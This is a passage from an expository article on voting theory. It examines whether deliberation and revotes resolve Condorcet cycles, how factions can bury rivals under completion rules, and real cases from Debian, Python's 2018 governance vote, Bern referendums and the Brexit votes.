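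The nine polls asked people to rank options on 13 issues, which the researchers sorted by how much public attention they had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Options | Average share fitting the best line, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, sharing property taxes between towns) | 7 | 4 | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate (goals for electricity companies) | 3 | 4 or 5 | 30.8% | 42.4% |
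| High (an airport, the British monarchy, Australia's head of state) | 3 | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The share rose clearly on the issues with low or moderate attention but not on the three prominent ones. Those three also had the fewest options and therefore the highest floor, but the pattern remained after the researchers roughly adjusted for this. They think people had already discussed the prominent issues so much that a weekend of deliberation added little.

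Some of the gain may have come from people forming an opinion at all. In three of the Texas polls, only about two thirds of the participants gave a single first choice among the electricity policies before deliberating, and at least 95 per cent did afterwards. The ratio of people who fit the line to people who gave a first choice fell slightly in all three, for example from 63 to 58 per cent. This ratio still rose on most of the other issues with low or moderate attention, and on tax-sharing it rose from 57 to 82 per cent.

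On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points among the half of participants who knew more facts about the subject at the end of the weekend, and by 5.2 points among the rest. This fits the idea that learning produces the effect, although the two halves may also have differed in other ways.

On nine of the 13 issues, participants agreed less about the best option after deliberating. In one Texas poll, the most popular electricity policy had 72 per cent of the first choices before the weekend, while the most popular one afterwards had 35 per cent. This is good evidence that people can disagree more about the answer while their rankings become more orderly, which is the distinction central to meta-agreement.

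However, the study has a serious gap as evidence about revotes, because the debates had no cycle among the leading options to remove. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend. The share of voters who fit the best line is also a poor guide to whether a particular vote has a Condorcet winner. On the 45 ballots, 24 voters (53 per cent) fit the line C, A, B, E, D, yet there is no Condorcet winner. Two of the Texas polls with five options had one even though only 36 and 33 per cent of the participants fitted the best line after the debate.

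The debates changed the winner on eight of the 13 issues. In Australia, the Condorcet winner changed from a president elected by the people to one appointed by parliament. It did not change among 227 people from the original sample who did not attend and answered the questions again later. Reopening a debate can therefore change an organisation's opinion a lot, whether or not there was a cycle before.

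### An experiment in New Haven

A simple comparison of opinions before and after a weekend cannot show which part of the experience changed them. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, therefore built an experiment into the Connecticut poll, which covered New Haven's airport and the sharing of property taxes between towns. They randomly assigned small groups to discuss one topic or the other first, and questioned everyone again before the groups switched topics. The table shows the share whose rankings fitted the best line:

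| Topic | When the group discussed it | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-sharing | first (68 people) | 47% | 78% | 76% |
| Tax-sharing | second (64 people) | 56% | 63% | 84% |
| Airport | first (64 people) | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| Airport | second (68 people) | 82% | 88% | 84% |

On tax-sharing, each group made its big gain when it discussed the subject. The order of discussion was random, so the discussion and the accompanying expert panel very probably caused most of the gain. On the airport, the changes were small and had little to do with the order. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the airport in the previous year but had mentioned tax-sharing only seven times, which again suggests that debate helps most on unfamiliar questions.

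That is discouraging for a revote, because voters who have just produced a cycle have usually debated the question already. The people who discussed tax-sharing first came back to it on the Sunday, and the share who fitted the line did not rise further. But they had not seen vote results in between, and a cycle might give people something new to discuss. It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive in an ordinary meeting without briefing papers, moderators or experts.

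### Simulated debates

Computer models, unlike the Deliberative Polls, can start with cycles. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), simulated voters take turns announcing a ranking of three candidates. After each announcement, the other voters adopt a compromise between their own ranking and the announced one. A number between 0 and 1, called the bias, sets how much weight they give their own ranking.

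The debates tended to bring preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows some ties. But when voters were strongly biased towards their own opinions, debate tended to make the group's preferences incoherent. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) repeated part of the work with strict rankings and three ways of measuring the distance between them. With a bias below 0.73, no cycles remained under any of the three measures. With a bias between 0.73 and 0.85, debate could create a cycle in a group that had none under one of the measures.

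The arithmetic shows how this can happen. The measure in question counts the pairs of candidates that two voters rank differently. With a bias of 0.8, a voter chooses the ranking that minimises

0.8 × (distance from the voter's own ranking)² + 0.2 × (distance from the announced ranking)².

Suppose a voter who ranks the candidates X, Y, Z hears the opposite ranking, Z, Y, X, which differs on all three pairs. Keeping the original ranking scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and swapping one pair scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so the voter swaps, since a lower score is better. If the voter instead hears Y, Z, X, which differs on two pairs, keeping the original ranking scores 0.8 and swapping one pair scores 1.0, so the voter keeps it. Voters this stubborn move only when they hear the exact opposite of their ranking, so the debate has no effect once no two opposite rankings remain. None of the rankings X, Y, Z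 and Y, Z, X and Z, X, Y are opposites, so a group can get stuck on those three and have a cycle.

These simulations are only weak evidence about real debates. The simulated voters exchange rankings without giving reasons, and when they are open-minded, cycles disappear mainly because everyone ends up with nearly the same ranking. In the Deliberative Polls, by contrast, agreement on the best option usually fell. Still, the warning about stubborn voters seems relevant to an organisation whose members have just campaigned against one another.

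Deliberation in the model may also be unfair. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a version in which voters differed in influence. Almost no debate ended with incoherent group preferences, but the result depended heavily on who spoke first. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anyone else's in 35 to 37 per cent of debates, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary participant. Larger gains in orderliness also tended to come with a stronger advantage for early speakers. If real meetings work in a similar way, a chair who chooses the first speaker has some of the power over the result that a completion rule is meant to take away.

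Sahrani also built a model that comes closer to meta-agreement, in which voters discuss both their own policy views and where the candidates stand. Debate reduced cycles in this model too. Sahrani took the voters' opinions from an American deliberation experiment called America in One Room, but had to invent the candidates because the experiment did not ask for rankings. The model predicted individuals' final opinions less well than assuming that nobody had changed their mind. Sahrani concluded that it was a bad approximation of human deliberation, so its results are weak evidence that real deliberation reduces cycles.

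### How debate could make things worse

Some critics doubt that meta-agreement is any easier to reach than ordinary agreement. As Sahrani explains, Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argued in 2013 that the participants would need to understand the line in the same way and agree on where every option belongs on it. The line also has to set two considerations against each other, and anyone who values a balance between them for its own sake adds another dimension. The club's members might all say that the hall is a question of value for money, while some mean the lowest bill this year and others the lowest cost over 30 years.

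Even complete agreement about the line may not be enough to remove a cycle. In the example of the country at war, the all-or-nothing group could accept that the question is how hard to fight and still think that a half-hearted war is the worst choice. That opinion is consistent, so the others cannot expect to change it just by clarifying the question.

The Deliberative Polls partly answer these objections. They show that debate can make many more people's rankings fit a single line, though not everyone's, and in most groups that is probably enough to make a cycle less likely. This is less reassuring for a group that already has a cycle, because the few people whose rankings still don't fit may be the ones who sustain the cycle.

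Debate can also introduce a consideration that only some people take up, as when the three club members started to worry about the building fund. Something similar happened in the Australian poll. Before the weekend, the line that fitted the most people put an elected president between an appointed president and the Queen. Afterwards, the best line had the appointed president in the middle. The share who fitted the best line rose from 79 to 88 per cent among the better-informed participants but fell from 86 to 68 per cent among the others. List and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the many people whose rankings still fitted the old line. The group as a whole kept a Condorcet winner, but the debate had made its preferences less orderly.

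### No direct test

None of these studies observed a group that had a cycle, debated and then voted again, so they did not test the claim that a debate after the count removes cycles. Richard Darlington's simulated electorates did vote again after failing to produce a Condorcet winner, but the program moved the voters without simulating a debate.

Britain's decision about leaving the European Union seemed for a while to be a natural test of whether deliberation removes cycles. In a late 2018 commentary, the researcher Simon Kaye cited polls in which majorities seemed to prefer the government's deal to remaining, remaining to leaving without a deal, and leaving without a deal to the government's deal. He thought debate among members of parliament might end the deadlock through meta-agreement, but warned that the House of Commons was seldom a good place for deliberation. The Commons rejected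 the deal three times in early 2019.

This was a setback for the hope that debate would settle the matter, but it provides little evidence about cycles. Kaye had pieced the cycle together from different polls, and in one survey he cited, the deal beat both alternatives. Members of parliament voted for or against proposals and did not rank them, so the votes cannot show whether their preferences formed a cycle before or after the debates.

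A proper test would need many groups that had a cycle before debating, with complete rankings from before and after the debate. It would also need some groups to vote again without debating, because a cycle that depends on a narrow majority can disappear when a few people change their minds or fail to turn up. If cycles disappeared just as often in those groups, an organisation could skip the debate and vote again. Cycles are rare enough in large electorates that researchers would probably have to use small groups or choose questions likely to produce cycles.

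## Strategic voting under completion rules and revotes

A debate can remove a cycle only if some of the voters whose ballots created it are willing to change their rankings, and some may have created it on purpose. Suppose B would beat every rival if everyone voted honestly, but one faction prefers A. Its members already rank A above B, so they cannot make A beat B by changing their ballots. But they can bury B, ranking B dishonestly low so that B loses to a third candidate. As long as B still beats A, A can win only if there is no Condorcet winner, so the rule for handling cycles determines what the faction can gain.

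Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more candidates can win, every ranked voting rule sometimes gives voters a reason to rank candidates dishonestly, unless the rule relies on chance or lets one voter decide the outcome.

### Dodgson on manufactured cycles

In 1876 Charles Dodgson described how voters can create a majority cycle by voting against their real preferences. Suppose a meeting votes on three candidates two at a time, and each is the favourite of about a third of the electors. A beats B. The contest between A and C then depends on B's supporters. Most of them may prefer A, but if the numbers are close, two or three of them can make C win by voting insincerely. A's supporters can then make C lose to B in the same way. The result is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

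Dodgson reduced this to a rule he wanted everyone to know: a voter who wants neither candidate in a contest should vote against the more popular one. He disliked the practice because it made an election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of what the electors wanted.

Dodgson's remedy was a preliminary vote on paper, with each elector's name on the outside of the folded sheet. Electors who do not know how the others are voting have less reason to misstate their views. If the papers show no cycle, a cycle can appear in the formal vote only if someone votes against their own paper, and the meeting will know who did. Dodgson did not expect this to stop tactical voters, because they considered the practice honourable, but he hoped it would make them feel more responsible.

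This protection is weaker once the ballots show a cycle. The chairman then announces how many changes each candidate needs, which gives anyone who wants to prolong the cycle the information that the preliminary vote was meant to withhold.

### An example with 100 voters

Suppose these are the voters' honest rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | A B C |
| 44 | B A C |
| 10 | C B A |

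B beats A by 54 to 46 and C by 90 to 10. If A's 46 supporters all vote A, C, B, then C beats B by 56 to 44, while A still beats C by 90 to 10 and B still beats A by 54 to 46. B's victory over A is the narrowest in this cycle, so the Schulze method, ranked pairs and minimax all elect A. The tactic depends on C, whom 90 of the 100 voters sincerely rank last.

A Condorcet-Hare hybrid still elects B. It eliminates C, who has only ten first choices, and B then beats A.

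The result depends on how many of A's supporters take part:

| A's supporters who rank B last | C against B | Schulze, ranked pairs, minimax | Revote rule | Condorcet-Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | C loses | B wins | B wins | B wins |
| 40 to 43 | C ties or wins narrowly | B wins | second vote | B wins |
| 44 | 54–46 | A and B tie | second vote | B wins |
| 45 or 46 | 55–45 or 56–44 | A wins | second vote | B wins |

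At least 45 of the 46 have to join in to elect A under the first three rules. Even if all of them do, three of C's supporters can still elect B by ranking B above C, which cuts C's victory over B to 53 to 47 and makes it the smallest.

B's supporters could retaliate by ranking A last. If both factions bury each other's candidate completely, C beats A 54 to 46 and B 56 to 44. C is then the Condorcet winner and wins under all these rules without a second vote. Each faction therefore has a reason to bury the other's candidate only if it expects the other faction to vote honestly.

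### The same ballots under a revote

A revote rule removes the main benefit of voting strategically. A's supporters cannot elect A in the first vote, because B beats A however they rank the other candidates. They can only stop B from winning, but this takes 40 of them instead of 45.

B's supporters can respond better than they could under a completion rule, because they have seen the counts. They know that B lost to C, which should surprise anyone who knows what A's supporters think of C. If seven of C's ten supporters put B first in the second vote, B has 51 first choices and wins whatever anyone else does. Green-Armytage points out that the voters who prefer the honest winner to the schemers' candidate are a majority, so they can always defeat the tactic by ranking the honest winner first. With only one vote, they would have to do this before they had any evidence of a plot.

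However, C's supporters may not want to abandon C, and if everyone votes as before, A's supporters can produce the same cycle again. Whether they gain from this depends on what happens when the second vote fails. If the organisation then makes no change, a cycle benefits anyone who prefers the status quo to B, which might include A's supporters even if they have given up hope of electing A. But if they would rather have B than no decision, blocking B hurts them unless they expect the other side to give in or not vote next time.

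A faction therefore has more reason to create a cycle under a completion rule if it wants to win, and under a revote rule if it wants to prevent a decision. A revote rule that eventually falls back on ranked pairs or the Schulze method can create both incentives, since the faction can delay the decision first and try to win later.

Candidates can also defeat the tactic by withdrawing. If C drops out of the 100-voter election, B wins, and C probably prefers B to A, as all of C's supporters do. Green-Armytage proved that this holds more generally in Condorcet-Hare elections where voters and candidates all lie on one line and prefer candidates closer to them. Whenever burying makes the honest Condorcet winner lose, some other candidate or group of candidates can reverse the loss by withdrawing, and would prefer to.

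But withdrawals create an opportunity for a more devious trick. Take these honest rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A B C |
| 10 | B A C |
| 10 | B C A |
| 35 | C B A |

B is the Condorcet winner. Suppose 32 of A's supporters vote A, C, B and the other 13 vote B, A, C. This creates a cycle, and a Condorcet-Hare count eliminates A and elects C. If B prefers A to C and believes the result is honest, B may withdraw to let A win. Green-Armytage calls this the "cooperative victim strategy". It works only if B is very trusting, and if B refuses to withdraw, A's supporters get the candidate they like least.

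### When the hybrids fail

The same four groups of voters also show the main weakness of the hybrids. If just 16 of A's 45 supporters rank B last, C beats B by 51 to 49, creating a cycle. B has only 20 first choices, so a Condorcet-Hare rule eliminates B, and A then beats C by 55 to 45. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax would still elect B. If all 45 ranked B last, those three rules would produce a tie between A and C.

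Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, gives a condition that explains the difference. If a candidate has an above-average share of first choices in the full field and in every smaller field that includes them, instant-runoff voting elects that candidate and no coalition can change the result. In the 100-voter example with 46 supporters of A, B meets the condition, with 44 per cent of first choices among three candidates and a majority against either rival alone. With 20 per cent of first choices, B fails it. The hybrids therefore protect a Condorcet winner with many first choices better than a compromise candidate with few.

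*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) gives a different test for ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax. B is safe from A's supporters if more voters rank B above both A and C than rank A above B. Voters who rank B above both have no reason to help A, so B keeps their votes against C. A cannot gain votes against B, because everyone who wants A to beat B already ranks A higher. In the example with 46 supporters of A, 44 voters rank B above both rivals and 46 rank A above B, so B is not safe. With more candidates, B has to pass the same test for every pair of rivals.

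### How often burying could succeed

Researchers usually measure vulnerability to strategic voting by starting with honest rankings and checking whether any group of voters could get a result they all prefer by changing their ballots. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman ran this test on 126,637 three-candidate elections constructed from German surveys about politicians (*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, 2015). A group could have changed the result in 15.4 per cent of them under minimax, which, with three candidates, picks the same winner as ranked pairs and the Schulze method. Under Condorcet-Hare, the figure was 2.0 per cent.

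These figures include every kind of dishonest ranking. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) counted burying separately, using American surveys. Under minimax, burying alone could have changed the result in 21 per cent of three-candidate elections and 33 per cent of five-candidate ones. Instant-runoff voting is immune to burying, but the hybrids are not, because they also use head-to-head contests.

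The three main completion rules, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, remain about equally vulnerable to strategic voting when there are more candidates. Durand tested them on American election ballots and Netflix users' film rankings, with at least five options in each case. In both collections, the shares of elections that a coalition could have changed differed by less than half a percentage point between the three rules. These results give an organisation worried about burying no reason to prefer one of them. Kemeny's rule was more vulnerable than all three once there were more than three options. Under instant-runoff voting, a coalition could have changed fewer than 12 per cent of the elections in the Netflix data, whatever the number of options. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that electing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise using instant-runoff voting,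 never creates an opportunity for strategic voting that instant-runoff voting alone would not.

Green-Armytage also simulated a version of Dodgson's procedure, called Dodgson-Hare, which lets candidates withdraw after a cycle and then holds further votes with eliminations if necessary. The table shows the percentage of three-candidate elections with 999 voters in which no group could gain by voting dishonestly:

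| Rule | One issue | Two issues | Four issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 84.0 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Condorcet-Hare | 81.5 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Dodgson-Hare, if nobody tricks a candidate into withdrawing | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Dodgson-Hare, if the trick works whenever the numbers allow | 70.0 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

The high scores are good evidence for letting candidates withdraw, but they provide little evidence about revotes. The simulation assumed that candidates withdraw when this elects someone closer to their own views. It did not model whether voters would recognise a false cycle or how they would vote the second time. It also assumed that the procedure always produces a winner, so it did not test the incentive to keep the status quo.

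These studies all measure how often a tactic is possible, not how often people would use it. They assume that the group knows everyone else's ballot, acts together and faces no counter-strategy from other voters. Actual use could be far less frequent, but nobody knows by how much because Condorcet methods have not been used in major public elections.

### Ranking a rival below the default option

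A default option gives voters another way to bury a rival. In Debian's count, an option must beat the default to stay in the contest, so a faction may be able to eliminate a rival without creating a cycle.

This led to an argument in 2014, after Debian's Technical Committee chose the program that starts the rest of the system when a computer boots. The leading options were systemd and upstart, and the default was "further discussion". The two programs tied with four votes each, as Corbet (2014) reported in *The Debian technical committee vote concludes*, and the chair used the casting vote to choose systemd.

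Thue Janus Kristensen then pointed out on a Debian mailing list how upstart's supporters could have won. Suppose systemd's four supporters ranked upstart second and further discussion, the default option, last, while upstart's four supporters ranked further discussion second and systemd last. Systemd would tie with further discussion, 4 to 4, and drop out. Upstart would beat further discussion 8 to 0 and win, and the chair could not use the casting vote.

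Kristensen proposed comparing only the final winner with the default. With the same ballots, the chair would choose systemd, systemd would fail to beat further discussion, and the committee would have to continue its discussion. Upstart's supporters would have nothing to gain from the tactic if they really preferred systemd to more discussion. But four members who preferred more discussion to systemd could still block it. Ian Jackson, a committee member who had suggested a different change, objected in an exchange with Kristensen (2014) that Kristensen's proposal would give the casting vote more power.

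The tactic is more limited than ordinary burying. In the 100-voter example, A's supporters could all rank the default above B, but B would still beat it by 54 to 46 if everyone else ranked B higher. The tactic works only if the faction is as large as the rest of the electorate, if some of the other voters honestly reject the rival too, or if the rival needs more than a simple majority. Another message on the list (2014) concerned the last case, since overriding the committee required a two-to-one majority. Under that rule, a third of the voters can remove an option that would beat every other option.

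The tactic is also hard to tell from an honest opinion. In an earlier ballot on the same subject, Jackson (2014, *Bug#727708*) ranked further discussion above every other option. A member might do this to block a rival, or because the committee was not ready to decide.

Debian's developers had already argued about this in 2006, during a vote on a documentation licence. One developer accidentally posted to a public list a ballot that ranked further discussion, the default option, second. Hertzog (2006), in *About the “condorcet” votes*, objected that such a vote meant "My option or none", and argued that voters should rank an option below the default only if it would harm Debian. A commenter replied that anyone who disagrees with a proposal would naturally rather do nothing than accept it. Another developer thought it insincere for voters to rank further discussion below options they disliked.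 Each side thus had a reason to see the other's way of voting as less honest.

### Information, risk and public ballots

Defenders of completion rules reply that burying is too difficult and risky to be a serious problem. A's supporters have to know that B is the rival to bury, that A will still beat C, and that nearly all of them will cooperate. In a large election with a secret ballot, they can't check that anyone has kept the agreement. If A's lead over C is small, they may also elect C by mistake. In the example with 45 supporters of A, if they buried B and just six of the B, A, C voters moved C above A, C would beat every other candidate.

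This argument is stronger for a large electorate than for a committee of eight, whose members may know one another's opinions well. Opinion polls can also provide much of the information, and the tactic is simple. In Green-Armytage's 2013 simulations, ranking one's candidate first and the candidate who would win under honest voting last succeeded in at least 92 per cent of the elections where minimax was vulnerable to any strategic voting.

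An organisation also cannot rely on the difficulty of the calculations to prevent strategic voting. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) notes that finding a successful set of dishonest ballots under minimax and ranked pairs is a hard computing problem in the worst case. But *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that computers can solve such problems efficiently when there are few candidates.

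Public ballots offer more protection, especially if people can vote again after seeing them. Accurate Democracy's *Loring One-winner Rule* proposes this for legislatures. When there is no Condorcet winner, the Condorcet-Hare winner and the chair's favourite go to a runoff, which is decided using the ballots already cast. Members who ranked the runoff winner above the loser may then ask to change that vote, and others may change theirs too. If the ballots show that a faction ranked an opposing policy unusually high, the majority can punish the faction by adopting that policy. The revote covers only the two finalists, partly because reopening the full rankings would give strategic voters more information to use.

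The punishment may be hard to carry out. In the 100-voter example, B's supporters would have to elect C, whom they like least. The threat might deter A's supporters in a legislature that votes every week, where a reputation for retaliating is useful, but it is less believable in a single election.

Publicity also exposes honest voters to pressure. After Hertzog's criticism, the developer who had posted the ballot by accident thanked him for the explanation and promised to cast another. His criticism may only have corrected a misunderstanding about the voting system, but it shows how easily a public ballot can lead someone to change a vote. Legislators usually have to account for their votes anyway, but a club electing its officers has a better reason to keep ballots secret. If it does, it will rarely be able to prove that a faction created a cycle.

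## What to do if the second vote fails

If the same people cast the same ballots again, the same cycle returns, whether honest voters or a faction produced it. A revote can succeed only if there is a change in the rankings, the turnout, the candidates or the rule for choosing a winner. An organisation that plans a revote should know which of these it expects to change, and what it will do if none does.

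### What has to change

With the 45 ballots, E would win the second vote if two people switched from preferring C to preferring E. E would also win if four of the seven people who voted CAEBD missed the second vote, because E would then beat C by 21 to 20 and become the Condorcet winner. Those four ranked E third, whereas ranked pairs, applied to the first ballots, would have elected A, their second choice.

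The Swiss canton of Bern once repeated a referendum. When its parliament passes a law, 10,000 voters can put an alternative version, called a people's proposal, on the ballot. Voters then compare each version with the existing law, and the two versions with each other. In February 2011, both versions of a vehicle tax beat the existing law, and the people's proposal beat parliament's version by only 165,862 to 165,728. Baumgartner and Bundi (2017) report in *Eventualantrag und Volksvorschlag im Kanton Bern* that a court ordered a recount, but it was no longer possible, so the canton voted again in September 2012.

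About 68,000 fewer people took part in the second vote, and the people's proposal won by 149,701 to 123,625. Parliament's version, which had beaten the existing law by almost 18,000 votes, now lost to it by more than 27,000. Neither vote produced a cycle, but head-to-head results can move this much in 19 months. We can't tell from the totals how much of the change came from new opinions and how much from different people voting.

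Reducing the number of candidates is the surest way to end a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, a vote between any two of them will produce a winner unless they tie. But dropping X elects Y, dropping Y elects Z and dropping Z elects X, so whoever chooses the candidate to drop also chooses the winner. Kaye, discussing a possible second referendum on leaving the European Union, called removing an option probably the simplest way out and arguably the most arbitrary.

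A fixed rule for dropping a candidate avoids that discretion, but it is itself a completion rule. In Condorcet's 60-voter example, Z has both the fewest first choices and the heaviest defeat. Dropping Z elects X, who also wins under the Condorcet-Hare rules.

Letting the voters choose whom to drop doesn't help either. Voters who can see that dropping X elects Y will want to drop X only if they want Y to win. Their preferences about whom to drop therefore form the same cycle as their preferences about whom to elect.

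### The Python vote of 2018

The developers of Python planned for repeated revotes when they had to choose a new form of government. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language, had stepped down as its "benevolent dictator for life" in July 2018. The developers first planned to use instant-runoff voting, but reconsidered after several of them objected to the rule and to the way a few people had settled it in person (Edge, 2018, *Python gets a new governance model*).

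Peters (2018), in *If you care about the voting method, please vote*, asked colleagues to vote in a poll where they could approve several voting rules. Of the 65 developers with accounts on the discussion site, 25 voted, and 21 of them approved "pure Condorcet", which elects a Condorcet winner but has no completion rule. The Schulze method did clearly worse. One developer later complained that they hadn't known the poll would change the rules.

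The poll did not offer a revote, although the result looks like a preference for one. The discussion in *Python Governance Electoral System* shows that the "pure Condorcet" option referred cycles to the board of the Python Software Foundation, which supports the language, while the Schulze option referred only ties. Developers offered different explanations for the result. Some people may have wanted a chance to debate and change their votes. Others may have found the Schulze method too hard to follow, and one developer thought people did not want to be "ruled by something they don't understand".

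Brett Cannon later rewrote the rules to include a revote. The final version, in *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018), accepts only a Condorcet winner. After a tie or a cycle, the developers would hold a new week-long election, "limited to the options involved in the tie or cycle", and repeat it until one option won. Cannon expected the prospect of weekly votes to be "scary enough" to make people change their rankings in the first revote.

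The limit on the options caused some disagreement. Donald Stufft had added it when the project moved its vote to CIVS, which cannot reopen a finished election. Under the earlier plan, voting would have continued for another week, and people who were happy with their rankings would not have had to vote again, as they must in a new election. Stufft wanted at least to let people skip the new election if they did not mind which of the tied options won. He also guessed that the Smith set would have no more than three members, which would make a second cycle less likely.

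Another developer preferred to rerun the whole election, because authors might withdraw their proposals, correct misunderstandings or improve the text after seeing the results. The developer also objected that minimax sometimes elects a candidate from outside the Smith set, so limiting the second ballot to that set could exclude the winner under a respected rule. As a compromise, the second ballot could include the Smith set and the winner under each rule that CIVS offers.

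If the debate is meant to change voters' minds, it makes more sense to rerun the full election, since new rankings could make an excluded candidate the Condorcet winner. Limiting the second ballot to the Smith set would also change nothing in some of the hardest cases, such as the 45-ballot example, where all five candidates belong to the set.

The developers also disagreed about what to do if a second vote failed. Some wanted to keep debating until there was a clear result. Others suggested rolling a die, asking van Rossum, asking the foundation's board or holding a final vote in which the option with the most first choices would win. One developer argued that a tie means the proposals are "not ripe for voting yet" and need a compromise. Another pointed out that the project had no means of binding itself, so if a debate was going well when the time came to toss a coin, people would probably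 ignore the rule and keep talking.

The Python project never used its revote rule. Durbin (2018), in *Python governance vote (December 2018)*, announced that 62 of the 94 eligible developers had voted and that a proposal for a five-member steering council was the Condorcet winner. It beat all seven other options, including "further discussion", and its smallest margin was 17 votes (37 to 20). Each of the other options also beat every option ranked below it, so the results contained no cycle. The project's experience is therefore not evidence that a revote rule works.

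### Voting until somebody wins

Unlimited rounds are attractive because the eventual winner will have beaten every rival. Nobody has to defend a completion rule, and tired voters have a reason to compromise.

After repeated revotes, voters may compromise because they are exhausted rather than because they agree. Each round also takes time and probably drives away some voters, which gives the most persistent people more influence. Even if each revote had a 50% chance of producing a winner, one organisation in eight would still have none after three revotes. The chance of success would probably fall with each round, because the groups still without a winner would tend to be those whose members had firm opinions.

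Python's rule did not limit the number of rounds, but Cannon and colleagues wanted a decision by the end of 2018, or at the latest by the project's main American conference the following spring, "to avoid a PR crisis". If a cycle had lasted until then, the developers would have needed another way to decide. Debian's instruction to repeat a failed leadership election "many times if necessary" is more practical because two other officers can make urgent decisions in the meantime.

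In 2019, the British House of Commons held repeated votes on leaving the European Union, though to break a different kind of deadlock. On 27 March, it voted yes or no on eight options, and all eight failed. On 1 April, it voted on four, which also failed, although a customs union lost by only 276 to 273. Two days later, a proposal for a third round tied at 310 votes each, and the Speaker followed precedent by casting the deciding vote against it.

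Each option lacked a majority, but these votes did not reveal a cycle, because members never compared the options with one another. If we treat every "no" as a preference for doing none of these things, that default beat every option and so was the Condorcet winner. Some members may have voted against options they could accept, hoping to get something better later.

The Commons votes on Brexit show that voting again can fail to break a deadlock when little else has changed. Narrowing the list of options brought one close to a majority, but none reached it. The deadlock ended only after the general election of December 2019 had replaced many of the MPs.

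### Letting a person or an outside body decide

A casting vote or an outside board can settle a cycle the same day. Whoever decides can also consider what rankings leave out, such as how strongly people feel or whether a proposal is practical.

Python's developers had little enthusiasm for letting the foundation's board choose the winner. One said the board had no more expertise than a stranger tossing a coin, and others did not want it involved in developing the language. Another suggestion was that the board choose only a voting rule, which officials would then apply to the ballots already cast. In practice, this would give the board almost as much power. On the 45 ballots, it could elect A, E or C by choosing ranked pairs, the Schulze method or a Condorcet-Hare rule.

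Limiting the options open to the person deciding reduces their power. In Debian, for example, the casting vote is used only to choose among options that the completion rule leaves tied. An organisation without a completion rule could limit the choice to the Smith set, but this excludes nobody when every candidate is in the Smith set. The person deciding should also have no stake in the result, and such a person can be hard to find in a small club.

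### Making no decision

Dodgson proposed electing nobody if the cycle persisted. This avoids electing anyone whom a majority ranks below a particular rival. It suits decisions that an organisation doesn't have to make, such as whether to build a new clubhouse, but works much less well for an office that somebody must hold.

Making no decision after the second vote fails can produce the outcome voters like least. Under the law in March 2019, Britain would leave the European Union without a deal if nothing else happened. The Commons rejected leaving without a deal by 400 votes to 160, but Britain would still have left that way by default if the government and the European Union had not agreed to delay the departure.

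A default option on the ballot helps to tell these cases apart. If it loses to every candidate, as "further discussion" did in the Python vote, electing nobody overrules every majority that preferred a candidate to the default.

### Using a completion rule after all

An organisation can apply a completion rule to the ballots from the second vote. By then, voters have seen the first counts and heard the arguments, so their rankings should be better informed than in the first vote. Voting again also gives them a fair chance to find a Condorcet winner before the rule overrides any majority.

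The drawback is that the fallback rule affects how people vote in the revote. Suppose the 45 voters know that ranked pairs will decide the result if the second vote fails. A's supporters can then win by voting as they did the first time, so they have no reason to compromise. If the organisation has chosen the Schulze method instead, the same is true of E's supporters.

Bern has written a completion rule of this kind into law, although it uses it after the first vote. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, describes a referendum of 28 November 2004 on how the canton should raise its employees' pay. Under the existing law, everyone's pay rose automatically each year. Parliament wanted rises to depend entirely on performance, and the people's proposal would have split the money equally between the two systems. The results formed a cycle:

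| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's version over the existing law | 109,812–102,796 | 7,016 |
| People's proposal over parliament's version | 106,063–101,586 | 4,477 |
| Existing law over the people's proposal | 106,832–104,144 | 2,688 |

(The second count follows Baumgartner and Bundi. Bochsler gives 106,863 votes for the people's proposal, which does not fit the total number of ballots.)

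Under Bern's rules, the contest between the two new versions matters only if both beat the existing law. The people's proposal did not, so parliament's version became law without a second vote. Many other assemblies would first have chosen between the two new versions and then voted on the winner against the existing law. That procedure would have kept the existing law.

The people's proposal would have won under the completion rules based on margins, because its only defeat was the narrowest. Parliament's version would have won under a rule that measures defeats by the number of votes for the winning side, as Debian's does. So each of the three options wins under some reasonable procedure, and Bern avoided an argument about which one to use only because the ballot paper had explained the rule.

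The rule may also have encouraged the cycle. The right-wing parties recommended ranking parliament's version first and the people's proposal last, behind the existing law, even though the people's proposal went halfway towards what they wanted. Bochsler thinks they were probably burying it. If 1,345 people who preferred the existing law to the people's proposal had answered the other way, the people's proposal would have been the Condorcet winner. But some voters may sincerely have disliked a mixed system, and the canton did not publish individual ballots, so the burying is unproved.

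Bochsler shows that voter confusion is not needed to explain the result. In 354 of the 389 municipalities, the local totals contained no cycle, yet adding up just those 354 produces one. Some newspapers blamed confusion because the ballot paper asked three separate questions and a person could give inconsistent answers.

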